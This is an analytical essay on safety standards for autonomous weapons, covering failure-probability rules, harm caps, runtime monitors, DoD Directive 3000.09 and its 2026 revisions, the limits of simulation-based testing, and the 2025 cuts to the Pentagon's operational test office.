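Engineers can estimate how often a fuse fails from the record of similar fuses, but programmers write most weapon software for a single application, so there is seldom a comparable record. For software, MIL-STD-882E therefore replaces the probability of failure with the degree of control that the software has. *Software System Safety Process in 882E* (Smith, 2012) describes this assessment as part of the mandatory safety process.

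The standard has five categories of control. Software is in the autonomous category if it controls dangerous hardware and nobody could intervene in time to prevent an accident. It is semi-autonomous if a person or an independent safety device would have time to intervene. The other categories cover software with several independent safeguards, software that only provides information, and software with no effect on safety.

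Combining the category with the severity gives an index from 1 to 5, which determines how much work the developers must do. The index is 1 for software in the autonomous or semi-autonomous category that could kill someone. The developers must then analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. If the software has several independent safeguards, the index is 2 and they can skip the code analysis. If they don't complete the tasks for index 1, they must record the software's contribution to the risk as high.

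This avoids invented probabilities and puts the most work into the software that could do the most damage. But completing the tasks does not show how often the software fails. Engineers could complete every task for index 1 on two weapons, even if one attacks the wrong vehicle once in 100 uses and the other once in 100,000. It is also unclear what analyzing the code would reveal about a recognition network, because the network's errors come from millions of learned numbers rather than a line that a programmer could inspect.

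### One in a billion, and one casualty in 10,000 missions

Rules for nuclear weapons and test ranges do set numerical limits on the probability of failure. In 1968 the United States adopted safety criteria for nuclear warheads, often called the Walske criteria after the official who signed them. In normal conditions, such as storage and transport, the probability that a faulty component causes a nuclear explosion must be below 1 in a billion over the warhead's life. In any one accident, such as a fire or a plane crash, it must be below 1 in a million.

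Test ranges limit expected casualties instead. If accident $i$ has probability $p_i$ and would injure or kill $N_i$ people, the expected number of casualties is

$$E_c = \sum_i p_i N_i.$$

The Range Commanders Council, which writes common rules for US test ranges, limits expected casualties ($E_c$) among the general public to 1 in 10,000 per mission. It also caps any one person's chance of becoming a casualty at 1 in a million.

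The nuclear rule limits the probability of one type of event, however many people it would kill. Under the range rule, the more people an accident would injure, the lower its probability must be. An accident that is a mission's only risk may happen once in 10,000 missions if it would injure one person, but only once in a million if it would injure 100. For an accident with 100,000 casualties, the range rule's limit is 1 in a billion, the same as the nuclear rule's, but the range rule applies to a single mission and the nuclear rule to a warhead's whole life.

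Nobody could check a limit of 1 in a billion by trials, so warhead designers rely on physical barriers instead. A strong switch isolates the detonators until it receives a specific signal, and a weak part is meant to fail early in a fire, disabling the warhead before the heat can damage the switch. Engineers can test the temperature at which each part fails. A recognition program has no comparable part that disables it before it misidentifies a bus as a tank.

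Range safety officers also have an advantage over a weapon's testers, because a broken rocket does not steer towards anyone. They can work out where debris might fall and count the people who live there. But an autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for a target steers towards it, so the number of people in the area is a poor guide to the harm, and the analyst needs the probability of the mistake.

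### Limiting what one failure can do

The strictest worst-case rule is that the weapon must not fail in any scenario within a stated envelope, such as winds below 15 metres per second and no jamming. With $m(x)$ as the margin by which the weapon avoids failure and $E$ as the envelope, the rule is

$$m(x) > 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in E.$$

A worst-case rule doesn't require knowing how often each scenario occurs, so it still holds when an enemy chooses the conditions, as long as they stay within the envelope. But testers can't show by sampling that a weapon meets the rule. They need a proof or a continuity argument, which may work for flight but not for recognition.

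A cap on harm is easier to establish because it allows for failure. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, argued for this approach in his 2016 report *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. He pointed out that a malfunctioning autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and that other weapons of the same type could fail in the same way at the same time. He therefore wanted decisions about a weapon's use to be guided by the damage it could do before a human regained control.

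This damage can be written in a simple form. If each wrong attack causes at most harm $h$, the weapon carries $M$ munitions, it can make $r$ attacks per minute, and a human needs $t$ minutes to notice and stop it, then the harm is at most about

$$h \times \min(M,\; r\,t).$$

Suppose an air-defence battery has 16 missiles and fires four a minute. If an operator needs two minutes to stop it, it will fire about eight missiles in error at most. If the enemy jams the operator's link, it could fire all 16. Supervision limits how long a failure continues, but the first mistaken attack may be over before anyone reacts, as happened when a Patriot battery in automatic mode destroyed an F/A-18 in 2003.

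An army can reduce the possible damage further by restricting the weapon itself. A limit on the area protects everyone outside it, and a limit on time prevents the weapon from acting on old information. If buses pass through an area at random about once an hour, the chance that one appears is 15 per cent in ten minutes and 86 per cent in two hours. A limit on the number of attacks caps $M$. Restricting the weapon to certain types of target, such as radars, keeps it away from people if it recognises targets correctly, but whether it does is in doubt.

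In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut in Ukraine in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers. The drones' maker said that after a launch "we know everything will be dead" in the selected area. The operators had limited both the area and the number of drones, but neither limit would have protected a farmer in the field.

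Such limits also make the probability of failure easier to estimate. A weapon that may operate only for ten minutes over one valley will meet a much smaller range of scenarios than one that may roam over a whole region, so analysts are more likely to get the assumed distribution $Q$ right.

### Runtime monitors

A limit protects people only if something enforces it during the attack. Engineers can add a runtime monitor, a small separate program that checks the weapon's position, clock and number of attacks, and takes over if the main software is about to break a limit. It might make the munition turn back, climb or destroy itself. The limit can hold even if the main software is too complex to verify, because enforcement depends only on the monitor, the sensors it reads and the backup action.

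The monitor has to act early enough to keep the munition from crossing the boundary. Suppose the munition flies at 50 metres per second, the monitor takes two seconds to detect a problem and start a turn, the turn needs another 200 metres, and the position reading may be off by 40 metres. The monitor must then act 340 metres before the boundary. In an area of 2 kilometres by 2 kilometres, this leaves an inner square of 1,320 metres by 1,320 metres, or 44 per cent of the area, in which the munition can fly freely.

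Engineers can check these numbers in flight tests, and can sometimes prove that the backup action works. But if an enemy feeds the munition a false satellite position that is 500 metres out, it could cross the boundary without the monitor reacting. A monitor also has its own failure rate. US rules for the systems that destroy a stray rocket require a reliability of 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence. Under the zero-failure formula, showing this takes 2,995 trials, unless engineers can argue from the design and from tests of the parts. Even a worst-case rule therefore depends on a probability, though it is the probability that a simple device works rather than that a network recognises every bus.

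Monitoring the type of target is harder, because a second recognition program would probably share some of the first one's mistakes. A monitor works better when it measures something different. The radar-hunting munition could be allowed to attack only if it also detects a radar signal at the right frequency. A lorry with a roof rack or a receiving dish doesn't transmit one, so the munition wouldn't attack it even if the camera system mistook it for a radar. However, an enemy could then protect a radar by switching it off.

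### The two approaches applied to one weapon

A hypothetical carrier drone shows how much the choice of rule can matter. It has 20 small munitions and looks for armoured vehicles. In 1 use out of 200, it mistakes a single car for a military vehicle, releases one munition and kills the driver. In 1 use out of 100,000, it mistakes a column of refugees for an armoured column and releases all 20, each of which kills ten people.

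The expected number of deaths per use is

$$\frac{1}{200} \times 1 + \frac{1}{100{,}000} \times 200 = 0.005 + 0.002 = 0.007,$$

or 7 deaths in 1,000 uses. The worst case is 200 deaths. Between these lies the average harm in the worst outcomes, which financial analysts call conditional value at risk. If $H$ is the number of deaths in a use and $\alpha$ is the share of uses that count as the worst, it is

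$$\min_t \left\{\, t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(H-t,\,0)\big] \right\}.$$

The result for the worst 1 use in 1,000 can be checked by counting. Out of 100,000 uses, the worst 100 would on average include one attack on refugees, with 200 deaths, and 99 attacks on cars, with one death each. That makes 299 deaths, or about 3 per use.

The developers have money for one improvement. They could train the recognition program on more pictures of cars, which would reduce the single-car error to 1 in 2,000 but leave the refugee error as it is. Or they could add a monitor that allows one release and then requires an operator's approval. The monitor would limit the deaths among refugees to ten, but it would not prevent either error.

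| Measure | Unchanged | Better recognition | One release, then approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per 1,000 uses | 7 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| Deaths in the worst case | 200 | 200 | 10 |
| Average deaths in the worst 1 in 1,000 uses | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Average deaths in the worst 1 in 10,000 uses | 20.9 | 20.9 | 1.9 |
| Highest risk level under MIL-STD-882E | High | Serious | High |

The version with better recognition does best on expected harm, while the version with the monitor does best on the worst case and both averages. Under the MIL-STD-882E matrix, the monitor does not lower the rated risk, because a hazard that kills ten people is classed as catastrophic, the same as one that kills 200. The matrix also rates the single-car error as a high risk and the refugee error as only a serious one. All three versions would exceed the casualty limit for test ranges by factors of 25 to 70.

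The average of the worst outcomes is a compromise between the worst case and the probability of failure, but someone has to choose $\alpha$. The two improvements differ by a factor of about two when $\alpha$ is 1 in 1,000, and by a factor of 11 when it is 1 in 10,000. Unlike the worst case, this average can't be calculated without the probability of the refugee error.

The probability of the refugee error is the least reliable number in the example. Testers could confirm the rate of the single-car error in a few thousand camera flights, but they would need about 300,000 flights without a refugee error to show that it occurs in fewer than 1 use in 100,000. If its true rate were 1 in 10,000, the expected deaths per 1,000 uses would rise from 2.5 to 20.5 for the weapon with better recognition, but only from 5.1 to 6 for the weapon with the monitor. The monitor has the lower expected harm whenever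 the rate exceeds about 1 in 42,000, and showing that the rate is lower than that would take about 126,000 flights without the error. So unless the developers have very good evidence that the refugee error is that rare, the monitor is the safer choice even for someone who cares only about expected harm.

This suggests judging common failures by their probability, which testers can measure, and capping the harm from rare and severe ones, whose probability is too low to measure. However, the monitor would also make the drone less effective. Against 20 real tanks, the drone would destroy one and then wait for an answer, which it might never receive under jamming.

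### Would a human-operated weapon pass?

A worst-case rule can reject every weapon, since even an ordinary artillery shell can land on a school. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. A rule against any weapon whose failure could kill more than 100 people would have barred that ship from service, even though it had a human crew. Soldiers on the ground also attack the wrong people. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for human judgment, but he opens with his own platoon 20 hours into a firefight in Afghanistan, and soldiers that tired could not promise to make no mistakes.

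The worst case also depends on which accidents the analyst considers. The example assumes that one munition kills at most ten people, but a munition that hit a fuel tanker in a crowd could kill far more. Capping the number of munitions therefore does not strictly cap deaths. And someone who judged weapons only by their worst case would choose one that mistakenly kills up to ten people once in ten uses over one that mistakenly kills up to 20 once in a million uses.

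Comparing the weapon with human operators in the same task seems fairer than either rule alone. This standard would allow an imperfect weapon if it makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces. Kalra and Paddock could make this comparison for driverless cars because the government counts road deaths. Nobody has a similar count of soldiers' wrong attacks per engagement, partly because armies often do not learn whom they hit.

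The comparison also has to include how often each weapon is used and whether many units could make the same error. Suppose drone crews make 1,000 attacks in a year and attack the wrong target once in every 500, or twice in total. An autonomous weapon that errs half as often but makes 5,000 attacks would attack the wrong target five times. Copies of a program are also identical, unlike crews, so an autonomous weapon with a lower average error rate could still increase the chance of a disaster that involves the whole fleet.

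A probabilistic rule, by contrast, would accept almost any weapon if analysts could supply a low enough estimate of its probability of failure. For rare failures in a future war, there may be little evidence for that estimate. Officials could insist on a measured failure rate, but that would reject nearly every weapon, as a worst-case rule would. They could instead accept an estimate from a simulator, but any errors in the simulator could make the estimate wrong.

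### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US directive on autonomous weapons combines limits on harm with a promise about the probability of failure. The Department of Defense requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and an area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or request operator input. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the first version of the directive in 2012, explains in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the limit on area was new in 2023. He concludes that the Department cannot field autonomous weapons unbounded in time and geography.

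The directive also aims to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures", but it sets no number for an acceptable level. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon is robust enough. Scharre notes that the 2012 version used the stricter word "ensure". The under secretary for research and engineering must oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, which Scharre expects to help answer how safe a weapon must be. The directive doesn't specify the thresholds' values or form, so they could be failure rates, caps on harm or a mixture.

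The testing requirements are otherwise detailed. Developers must test hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour that emerges when parts of the system interact. They must show that they can quickly reprogram a weapon that behaves in unintended ways. After the first operational tests, they must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features, using automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. Testers may have to examine each new operating state separately. The Department must also monitor the weapon's surroundings in use and order more tests if those surroundings change.

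DoD Directive 3000.09 requires test plans to set a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". A weapon that could kill 200 people should therefore need stronger evidence than one that could kill a single driver, but the directive does not specify how much stronger. The risk matrix in MIL-STD-882E does not distinguish between these two weapons.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. Officials must review a weapon again if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change enough to fall outside the earlier approval. A failure rate holds only for one weapon under one distribution of scenarios, and this requirement is the part of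 the directive that comes closest to reflecting this.

Some weapons need no senior review, including supervised systems that defend a base or ship by striking objects, not people, when an attack leaves little time to respond or threatens to overwhelm the defence. A Patriot battery guarding a base against missiles seems to qualify, although Patriot's automatic mode has killed friendly airmen. These exempt systems still require testing. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for an urgent military need. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, describes an enacted provision on notification of such waivers.

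Outsiders can't easily judge how strictly officials apply the review. FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*, published before the 2023 revision, reported that about ten years after the directive first appeared, no part of the Department had yet triggered the full process.

### Revisions in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, relaying a Washington Post report, described the revision as still under way after the September talks in Geneva. No new version appears to have been published by the start of December.

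The memorandum contains no failure rate either. It defines reliability as performing "without failure, under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended ones. Reliability in this sense can be expressed as a probability of failure under a stated distribution of conditions. Robustness is closer to a worst-case requirement, but the memorandum does not limit how far outside the intended conditions a weapon must keep working. It also orders standard methods for testing military AI within 120 days and plans for an AI test range. If the methods specify how to estimate failure rates, they may matter more in practice than new wording in the directive.

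The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Coons and Reed, would write requirements for the review and verification of autonomous weapons into law.

According to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which draws on the Washington Post, American and Russian negotiators at the Geneva talks removed two requirements from an international draft. One was that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, which affects the probability of failure. The other was that a person check certain targets before an attack, which affects how far a failure can go before someone stops it.

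ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a Pentagon memorandum of 28 September on counter-drone weapons, some of which may be autonomous. Under the memorandum, commanders should weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using the weapon. If tests point to "low or manageable risk", officials will issue an interim approval. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

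If a counter-drone gun would save 20 soldiers in the months that further testing would take, and would kill two bystanders by mistake, delaying it would cause more deaths than it prevented. But the comparison requires estimates of both numbers, and "low or manageable" can describe almost any rate. An interim approval is easier to defend for a gun that has a range of only a few hundred metres and stops firing when the operator lets go than for a weapon that could make the same mistake 20 times before anyone noticed.

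## Is a probability from simulation evidence or false confidence?

An official who calls a weapon's risk "low or manageable" often relies on a simulator. There is disagreement about how far to trust a simulated failure rate. Corso and colleagues say that estimating the probability of failure is important for accepting a system, but they would also consider a system safe if an adequate search found no failures. They expect confidence in a system to grow as more simulation runs finish without a failure.

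Cummings (2026) warns in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI* that armies that test AI weapons only in simulation may never discover some of the weapons' failures. Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, wrote the paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a Swiss foundation.

*The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2025) also warns of "false confidence". Schmidt and Guertin use the phrase for trust in a weapon with a hidden flaw that only testing can reveal. This is a looser idea than the false confidence theorem. Both men ran the Pentagon's operational test office, so they are defending their old institution. They welcome simulation as a way to stretch scarce testers and range time, but say few projects have shown that model-based methods work for true operational testing in a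 changing battle.

In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends extensive simulation alongside live tests, adversarial tests and monitoring while the weapon operates. It cautions that nobody knows how black-box software will perform in scenarios that testers have not tried.

### Cummings's evidence from driverless cars

Companies that run automated cars on American roads must report crashes to the federal road safety agency. Cummings uses an earlier analysis of these reports to divide the 2023 crashes in California into four types.

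| What happened | Share of crashes | Did developers anticipate it, according to Cummings? |
|---|---|---|
| The car braked hard, possibly for an obstacle that did not exist, and another vehicle hit it from behind | 50% | No |
| The car responded badly to someone else's unexpected action | 33% | No |
| The car failed to detect something, such as a pole, a gate or a flooded road | 10% | Yes |
| The car detected everything but planned badly, for example around a bicycle | 7% | Yes |

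By this account, 83 per cent of the crashes were of types that emerged only once the cars were on real roads. Cummings's main example is an accident in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a car run by the company Cruise. The Cruise car braked but struck her too, and she fell underneath it, where it had no sensors. It then moved to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet, although its accelerometers had registered a collision. Cummings adds that the car had predicted the collision at least seven seconds ahead and had sped up.

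A simulator that ended each run at the first impact would have recorded the collision but not the dragging. Similarly, a weapon simulator that stopped at the first wrong attack would not show whether the weapon made more.

The crash reports are good evidence that developers overlooked important failures, but weaker evidence about simulation, because Cummings gives no data on what the companies had simulated or what their simulators could have shown. She says the cause of the false braking is unknown, but if shadows cause it, a simulator with realistic shadows might have revealed it.

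The percentages are also shares of crashes, not crash rates. Cummings finds it worrying that other vehicles hit automated cars from behind in 50 per cent of their crashes, compared with about 30 per cent for human drivers. But suppose that over the same distance, human drivers have 100 crashes and automated cars have 60, and each group is hit from behind 30 times. The share is then 30 per cent for human drivers and 50 per cent for automated cars, even though both are hit from behind equally often.

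In one respect, the road record may make autonomous weapons look better than they are. Cummings points out that all the companies use remote operators who interpret difficult scenes or take control, whereas weapons often move too fast for anyone to help. She wants governments to pay for physical test ranges and agree on specific test protocols. She does not want to ban AI in weapons, partly because civilian products use the same technology, but she considers generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, highly unsuitable for weapons. Some of her evidence is dated, such as a 53 per cent score on spatial reasoning from a 2023 paper.

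### How far clean runs can raise the odds of safety

Cummings's warning and Corso and colleagues' expectation can both be checked with a short calculation. Call a weapon unsafe if its real failure rate is above the permitted limit. Let $h$ be the probability that an unsafe weapon's failures are invisible in the simulator, so that it passes every run. If its failures are visible, it fails in a share $r$ of runs. The chance that an unsafe weapon completes $n$ runs without a failure is then

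$$h + (1-h)(1-r)^n \;\ge\; h.$$

A safe weapon completes them with a probability of at most 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of safety by the ratio of these two chances, so

$$\text{odds after} \;\le\; \frac{\text{odds before}}{h}.$$

Suppose that testers are 90 per cent sure beforehand that a weapon is safe (odds of 9 to 1) and that $h$ is 0.2. No number of clean runs can raise the odds above 45 to 1. The table shows how quickly the odds approach that ceiling if an unsafe weapon with visible failures fails once in 1,000 runs and a safe weapon never fails in the simulator.

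| Simulated runs without a failure | Odds of safety | Chance that the weapon is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 18 to 1 | 5.2% |
| 3,000 | 38 to 1 | 2.6% |
| 10,000 | 45 to 1 | 2.2% |
| 30 million | 45 to 1 | 2.2% |

Corso and colleagues are right that failure-free simulation runs raise confidence, but the gain is negligible after the first 10,000. Cummings is also right that simulation alone may never reveal some failures. Still, cutting the chance that a weapon is unsafe from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent is worthwhile, and the runs cost very little.

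The ceiling depends on $h$, which no simulation can measure. Raising the odds from 9:1 to 999:1 would require an $h$ below 0.9 per cent. Testers could estimate $h$ from earlier weapons by counting how many turned out to be unsafe in ways their simulators could not have shown. Cummings's 83 per cent would be the wrong figure to use, because it counts crashes and because a failure that nobody anticipated may still appear in a simulator. But $h$ could well be large. The simulator for Parashar and colleagues' robot arm, for instance, predicted few of the arm's real failures.

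A second simulator raises the ceiling if it can show failures that the first can't. If it can reveal half of the unsafe weapons that the first one misses, $h$ falls to 0.1 and the ceiling rises to 90 to 1.

Live trials can further raise the odds that a weapon is safe, but only slightly if unsafe weapons rarely fail. If every unsafe weapon fails in at least 1 per cent of uses, 299 representative live trials without a failure multiply the odds by about 20, from 45 to 1 to roughly 900 to 1. If unsafe weapons fail only once in 10,000 uses, the same trials raise the odds by 3 per cent.

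A failure in the simulator can be much more informative than a clean run. Suppose the simulator shows a failure for 80 per cent of unsafe weapons and, because of its own errors, for 10 per cent of safe ones. If the odds that a weapon is safe were 9 to 1 before the test, a failure lowers them to roughly even. Testers can then often recreate the conditions on a range to see whether the real weapon fails too, but they can't do this for a failure that the simulator didn't show.

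### Adding up the gaps

The limits from the earlier sections can be combined into a single bound:

$$p_{\text{real}} \;\le\; L\,p_{\text{sim}} + \delta + \varepsilon.$$

As before, $L$ limits how much more common a scenario can be in war than the analysts assumed, $\delta$ is the limit that matched trials set on missed failures, and $\varepsilon$ is the Good–Turing estimate of how often the weapon will meet a condition the simulator cannot represent.

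Suppose that 30 million clean runs have put $p_{\text{sim}}$ at 1 in 10 million and that $L$ is 20. Three hundred matched trials without a missed failure give a $\delta$ of 1 per cent, and the log gives an $\varepsilon$ of 2 per cent. Then

$$20 \times 10^{-7} + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.030002.$$

The total is about 3 per cent. The simulated failure rate contributes 2 in a million, or about one part in 15,000 of the total.

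The formula needs both terms because trials on a test range include only the conditions that testers set up. If the 300 matched trials were a random sample of real use, they would include unlisted conditions in the right proportion, and $\varepsilon$ would be unnecessary.

The 3 per cent is not a proven limit, because the 2 per cent for $\varepsilon$ is only an estimate. The figures for $p_{\text{sim}}$ and $\delta$ are upper limits, but each has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. Splitting a total 5 per cent chance of error equally among the three figures raises $\delta$ to about 1.4 per cent and $\varepsilon$ to about 2.9 per cent, for a total of about 4.3 per cent. This total still assumes that $L$ is correct and that the enemy will not introduce anything new.

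The 3 per cent figure is an upper bound on the weapon's failure rate, not a prediction of it. The weapon may cope with most unlisted conditions, and the true rate could be one in a million. But an army that will accept no more than one failure in 10,000 uses would need a bound 300 times lower. The table shows how much each kind of further evidence would help.

| Further evidence | New total |
|---|---|
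| 100 times as many simulated runs, all clean | 3.0% |
| Ten times as many matched trials, still with no missed failure | 2.1% |
| Ten times as many logged sorties, still with only 40 types of condition seen once | 1.2% |
| Both the matched trials and the sorties | 0.3% |

### Comparisons, repairs and growth curves

Defenders of simulation can reply that a simulator doesn't need to give an accurate failure rate to be useful. One use is to compare two designs, since errors that affect both equally cancel out. If $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the amounts by which the real failure rates of designs A and B exceed the simulated ones,

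$$p_{\text{real}}^A - p_{\text{real}}^B = \big(p_{\text{sim}}^A - p_{\text{sim}}^B\big) + (e_A - e_B).$$

Suppose munition A fails in 40 of every 100,000 simulated uses and munition B in 10. Both rely on a camera, and lorries with satellite dishes, which the simulator lacks, cause 20 more failures per 100,000 real uses of each munition. The real rates are therefore 60 and 30. The simulator underestimates both rates but correctly shows that B fails 30 fewer times per 100,000 uses.

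The simulator's errors cancel in a comparison only if the designs share the same weaknesses. Munition C also checks for a radar signal, so it does not misidentify dishes, and it fails in 15 of every 100,000 uses both in simulation and in reality. Munition B fails in 10 of every 100,000 uses in simulation but 30 in reality, so an army that chose by simulation would buy B, the worse weapon.

Simulation also helps engineers find failures to fix, and a fix can lower the real risk even if nobody knows the failure rate. The radar-hunting munition described earlier failed in 1 of every 100,000 simulated uses and 35 of every 100,000 real ones. If engineers use the simulator to find and fix the munition's failures involving roof racks, the real rate falls to 20 per 100,000, assuming the fix causes no new failures.

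However, clean runs after such repairs are weaker evidence than clean runs before them. Suppose a weapon has ten weaknesses and the simulator can reveal eight. Once engineers repair those eight, the simulator can't reveal the other two. For the repaired weapon, $h$ is 1, so further clean runs confirm the repairs but don't raise the odds that the rest of the weapon is safe.

Engineers can also follow their progress with a growth curve, which plots how the failure rate falls as they test and repair. The Department of Defense lists growth curves for autonomous systems among the guidebook's methods. A common version assumes that the total number of failures after $n$ runs is

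$$N(n) = a\,n^b,$$

which gives a current failure rate of $a\,b\,n^{b-1}$. If $b$ is below 1, the weapon is improving. With $a$ at 1 and $b$ at 0.5, the first 10,000 runs produce 100 failures, and the current rate is 1 in 200. If the trend continued, the rate would reach 1 in 10,000 after 25 million runs.

A simulator can complete 25 million runs, but the resulting failure-rate curve describes only the simulated weapon. Extrapolating a curve from live trials is also risky, because the remaining failures may be harder to find or repair than the earlier ones. Plotting simulated and live failure rates together would be more useful. If the simulated rate keeps falling while the live rate levels off, the simulator probably cannot show the remaining failures, and engineers should spend their time improving it or testing outdoors.

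### Assurance cases

The Department of Defense also recommends assurance cases in the guidebook. These are structured arguments like the safety case that UL 4600 requires for driverless cars, but their claims can go beyond safety. An assurance case for the weapon with the 3 per cent bound might include these claims.

| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The simulated weapon fails less than once in 10 million runs | 30 million clean runs | Testers labelled some civilian vehicles as targets |
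| Failing scenarios are at most 20 times as common in war as in the simulator | Records of operations and intelligence reports | The enemy buys more jammers |
| Only the real weapon fails in at most 1 per cent of listed scenarios | 300 matched trials | All the trials took place in clear weather |
| Conditions that the simulator lacks occur in about 2 per cent of uses | A log of 2,000 sorties | The enemy invents a decoy |

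A critic can dispute a line of this table more easily than a single probability. An intelligence officer who knows nothing about statistics can still object that the enemy has just bought jammers. Officials can also see which evidence to renew when the software or the theatre of war changes.

But arranging the evidence does not add to it. These four claims support a failure rate of roughly 3 per cent. If the developers concluded that the rate was less than 1 in 10,000, the claims would not support that conclusion, however many documents they attached. The conclusion also depends on every claim being true. If each has a 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20 per cent.

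When simulation can't support a claimed probability of failure, developers can sometimes make a weaker claim. In the assurance case, they could claim a limit on the harm from each mistake and use simulation as evidence about the runtime monitor that enforces it.

### DoD Manual 5000.101

The Pentagon's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, treats simulation as a complement to live data in operational and live-fire tests of autonomous systems and systems that use AI. Testers can use simulation to explore a wide range of conditions and study failures safely, but they must check that it faithfully represents the weapon and its surroundings.

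Every test strategy must include simulation for "infrequent and dangerous conditions", along with a plan to verify and validate it. Testers also have the least live data for checking the simulation in these conditions, as with the F-35's simulator. If a condition occurs once in 1,000 uses, there is a 74 per cent chance that 300 live trials drawn at random will not include it.

Testers can reduce this problem by staging the condition. Suppose they run 30 matched trials under a rare type of jamming and find no missed failure. The rate of missed failures under that jamming is then below about 1 in 10. If the jamming occurs in only 1 use in 1,000, those failures add at most about 1 in 10,000 to the overall rate. That limit no longer holds if the enemy makes the jamming common.

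The manual also requires testers to keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see, including examples unlike those used in training. This should catch a recognition program that does well only on familiar scenes because it has in effect memorised them. But the independent set may be partly or wholly synthetic, and withholding simulated scenes from developers will not reveal errors involving satellite dishes if the simulator has none.

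The Department of Defense excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" from the manual until procedures for testing them mature. The manual would therefore not cover a drone that learned its tactics by trial and error in a simulator, or a weapon that used one of the language models from the Minab test. The exclusion does not ban such weapons, and Directive 3000.09 would still apply to any autonomous ones. But their testers would have no agreed procedure for operational tests, even though these systems' behaviour is the hardest to predict.

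### Cuts to the test office

Checking a simulator requires staff as well as rules. On 27 May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered DOT&E, the operational test office, to shrink. His stated reason, in the Department of Defense memorandum *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), was that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require.

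The Pentagon's testing office had 94 staff, 82 of them civilians, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* reported that Hegseth's order would leave 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. The Pentagon expected to save over $300 million a year.

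Other accounts of the cuts differ. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a loss of nearly 100 civilian posts, more than the office reportedly had. Schmidt and Guertin write that the office lost 80 per cent of its resources, a broader measure than staff. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports a partial recovery to 45 positions by September 2025.

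*Weapon Systems Testing* (30 June 2026), by Congress's auditor, GAO, examined the effects. DOT&E had 173 weapon programmes on its oversight list in 2025. The officers who assess them told GAO that they had been assigned more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also said that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. Work on a support contract also stopped, which disrupted access to test data for about two months.

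This is evidence about the office's capacity, and the officers have an interest in protecting that capacity. GAO did not report that a weapon had failed in use because of the cuts. But a small team with no specialist in a weapon's field will find it harder to notice that a simulator leaves out something important. That raises $h$ in the earlier calculation and makes the developers' clean runs weaker evidence.

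Officials can also waive tests. In January 2026 the Pentagon created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute, according to a 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence policy website. The board could presumably set aside parts of DoD Manual 5000.101, though not the operational tests that the law requires. The strategy that set up the board also calls for the Pentagon to adopt the newest AI models within 30 days of their release, including generative models of the kind the manual excludes.

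According to War on the Rocks, DOT&E has dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list since the cuts, and the Pentagon relies on vendors' own benchmarks to evaluate AI. A vendor that builds both the software and its tests is likely to overlook the same conditions in both.

In January 2026, Hegseth argued that moving too slowly endangers the United States more than imperfect AI does. That could be true of a particular weapon, but fewer tests make it harder to tell.

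### The GAO report of October 2026

GAO published a further report on 14 October 2026, on the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI, not simulation. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the division in charge of the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in its plan were still incomplete. A council meant to share advice across the Pentagon did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and during that time some parts of the department had difficulties that more collaboration might have eased. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing.

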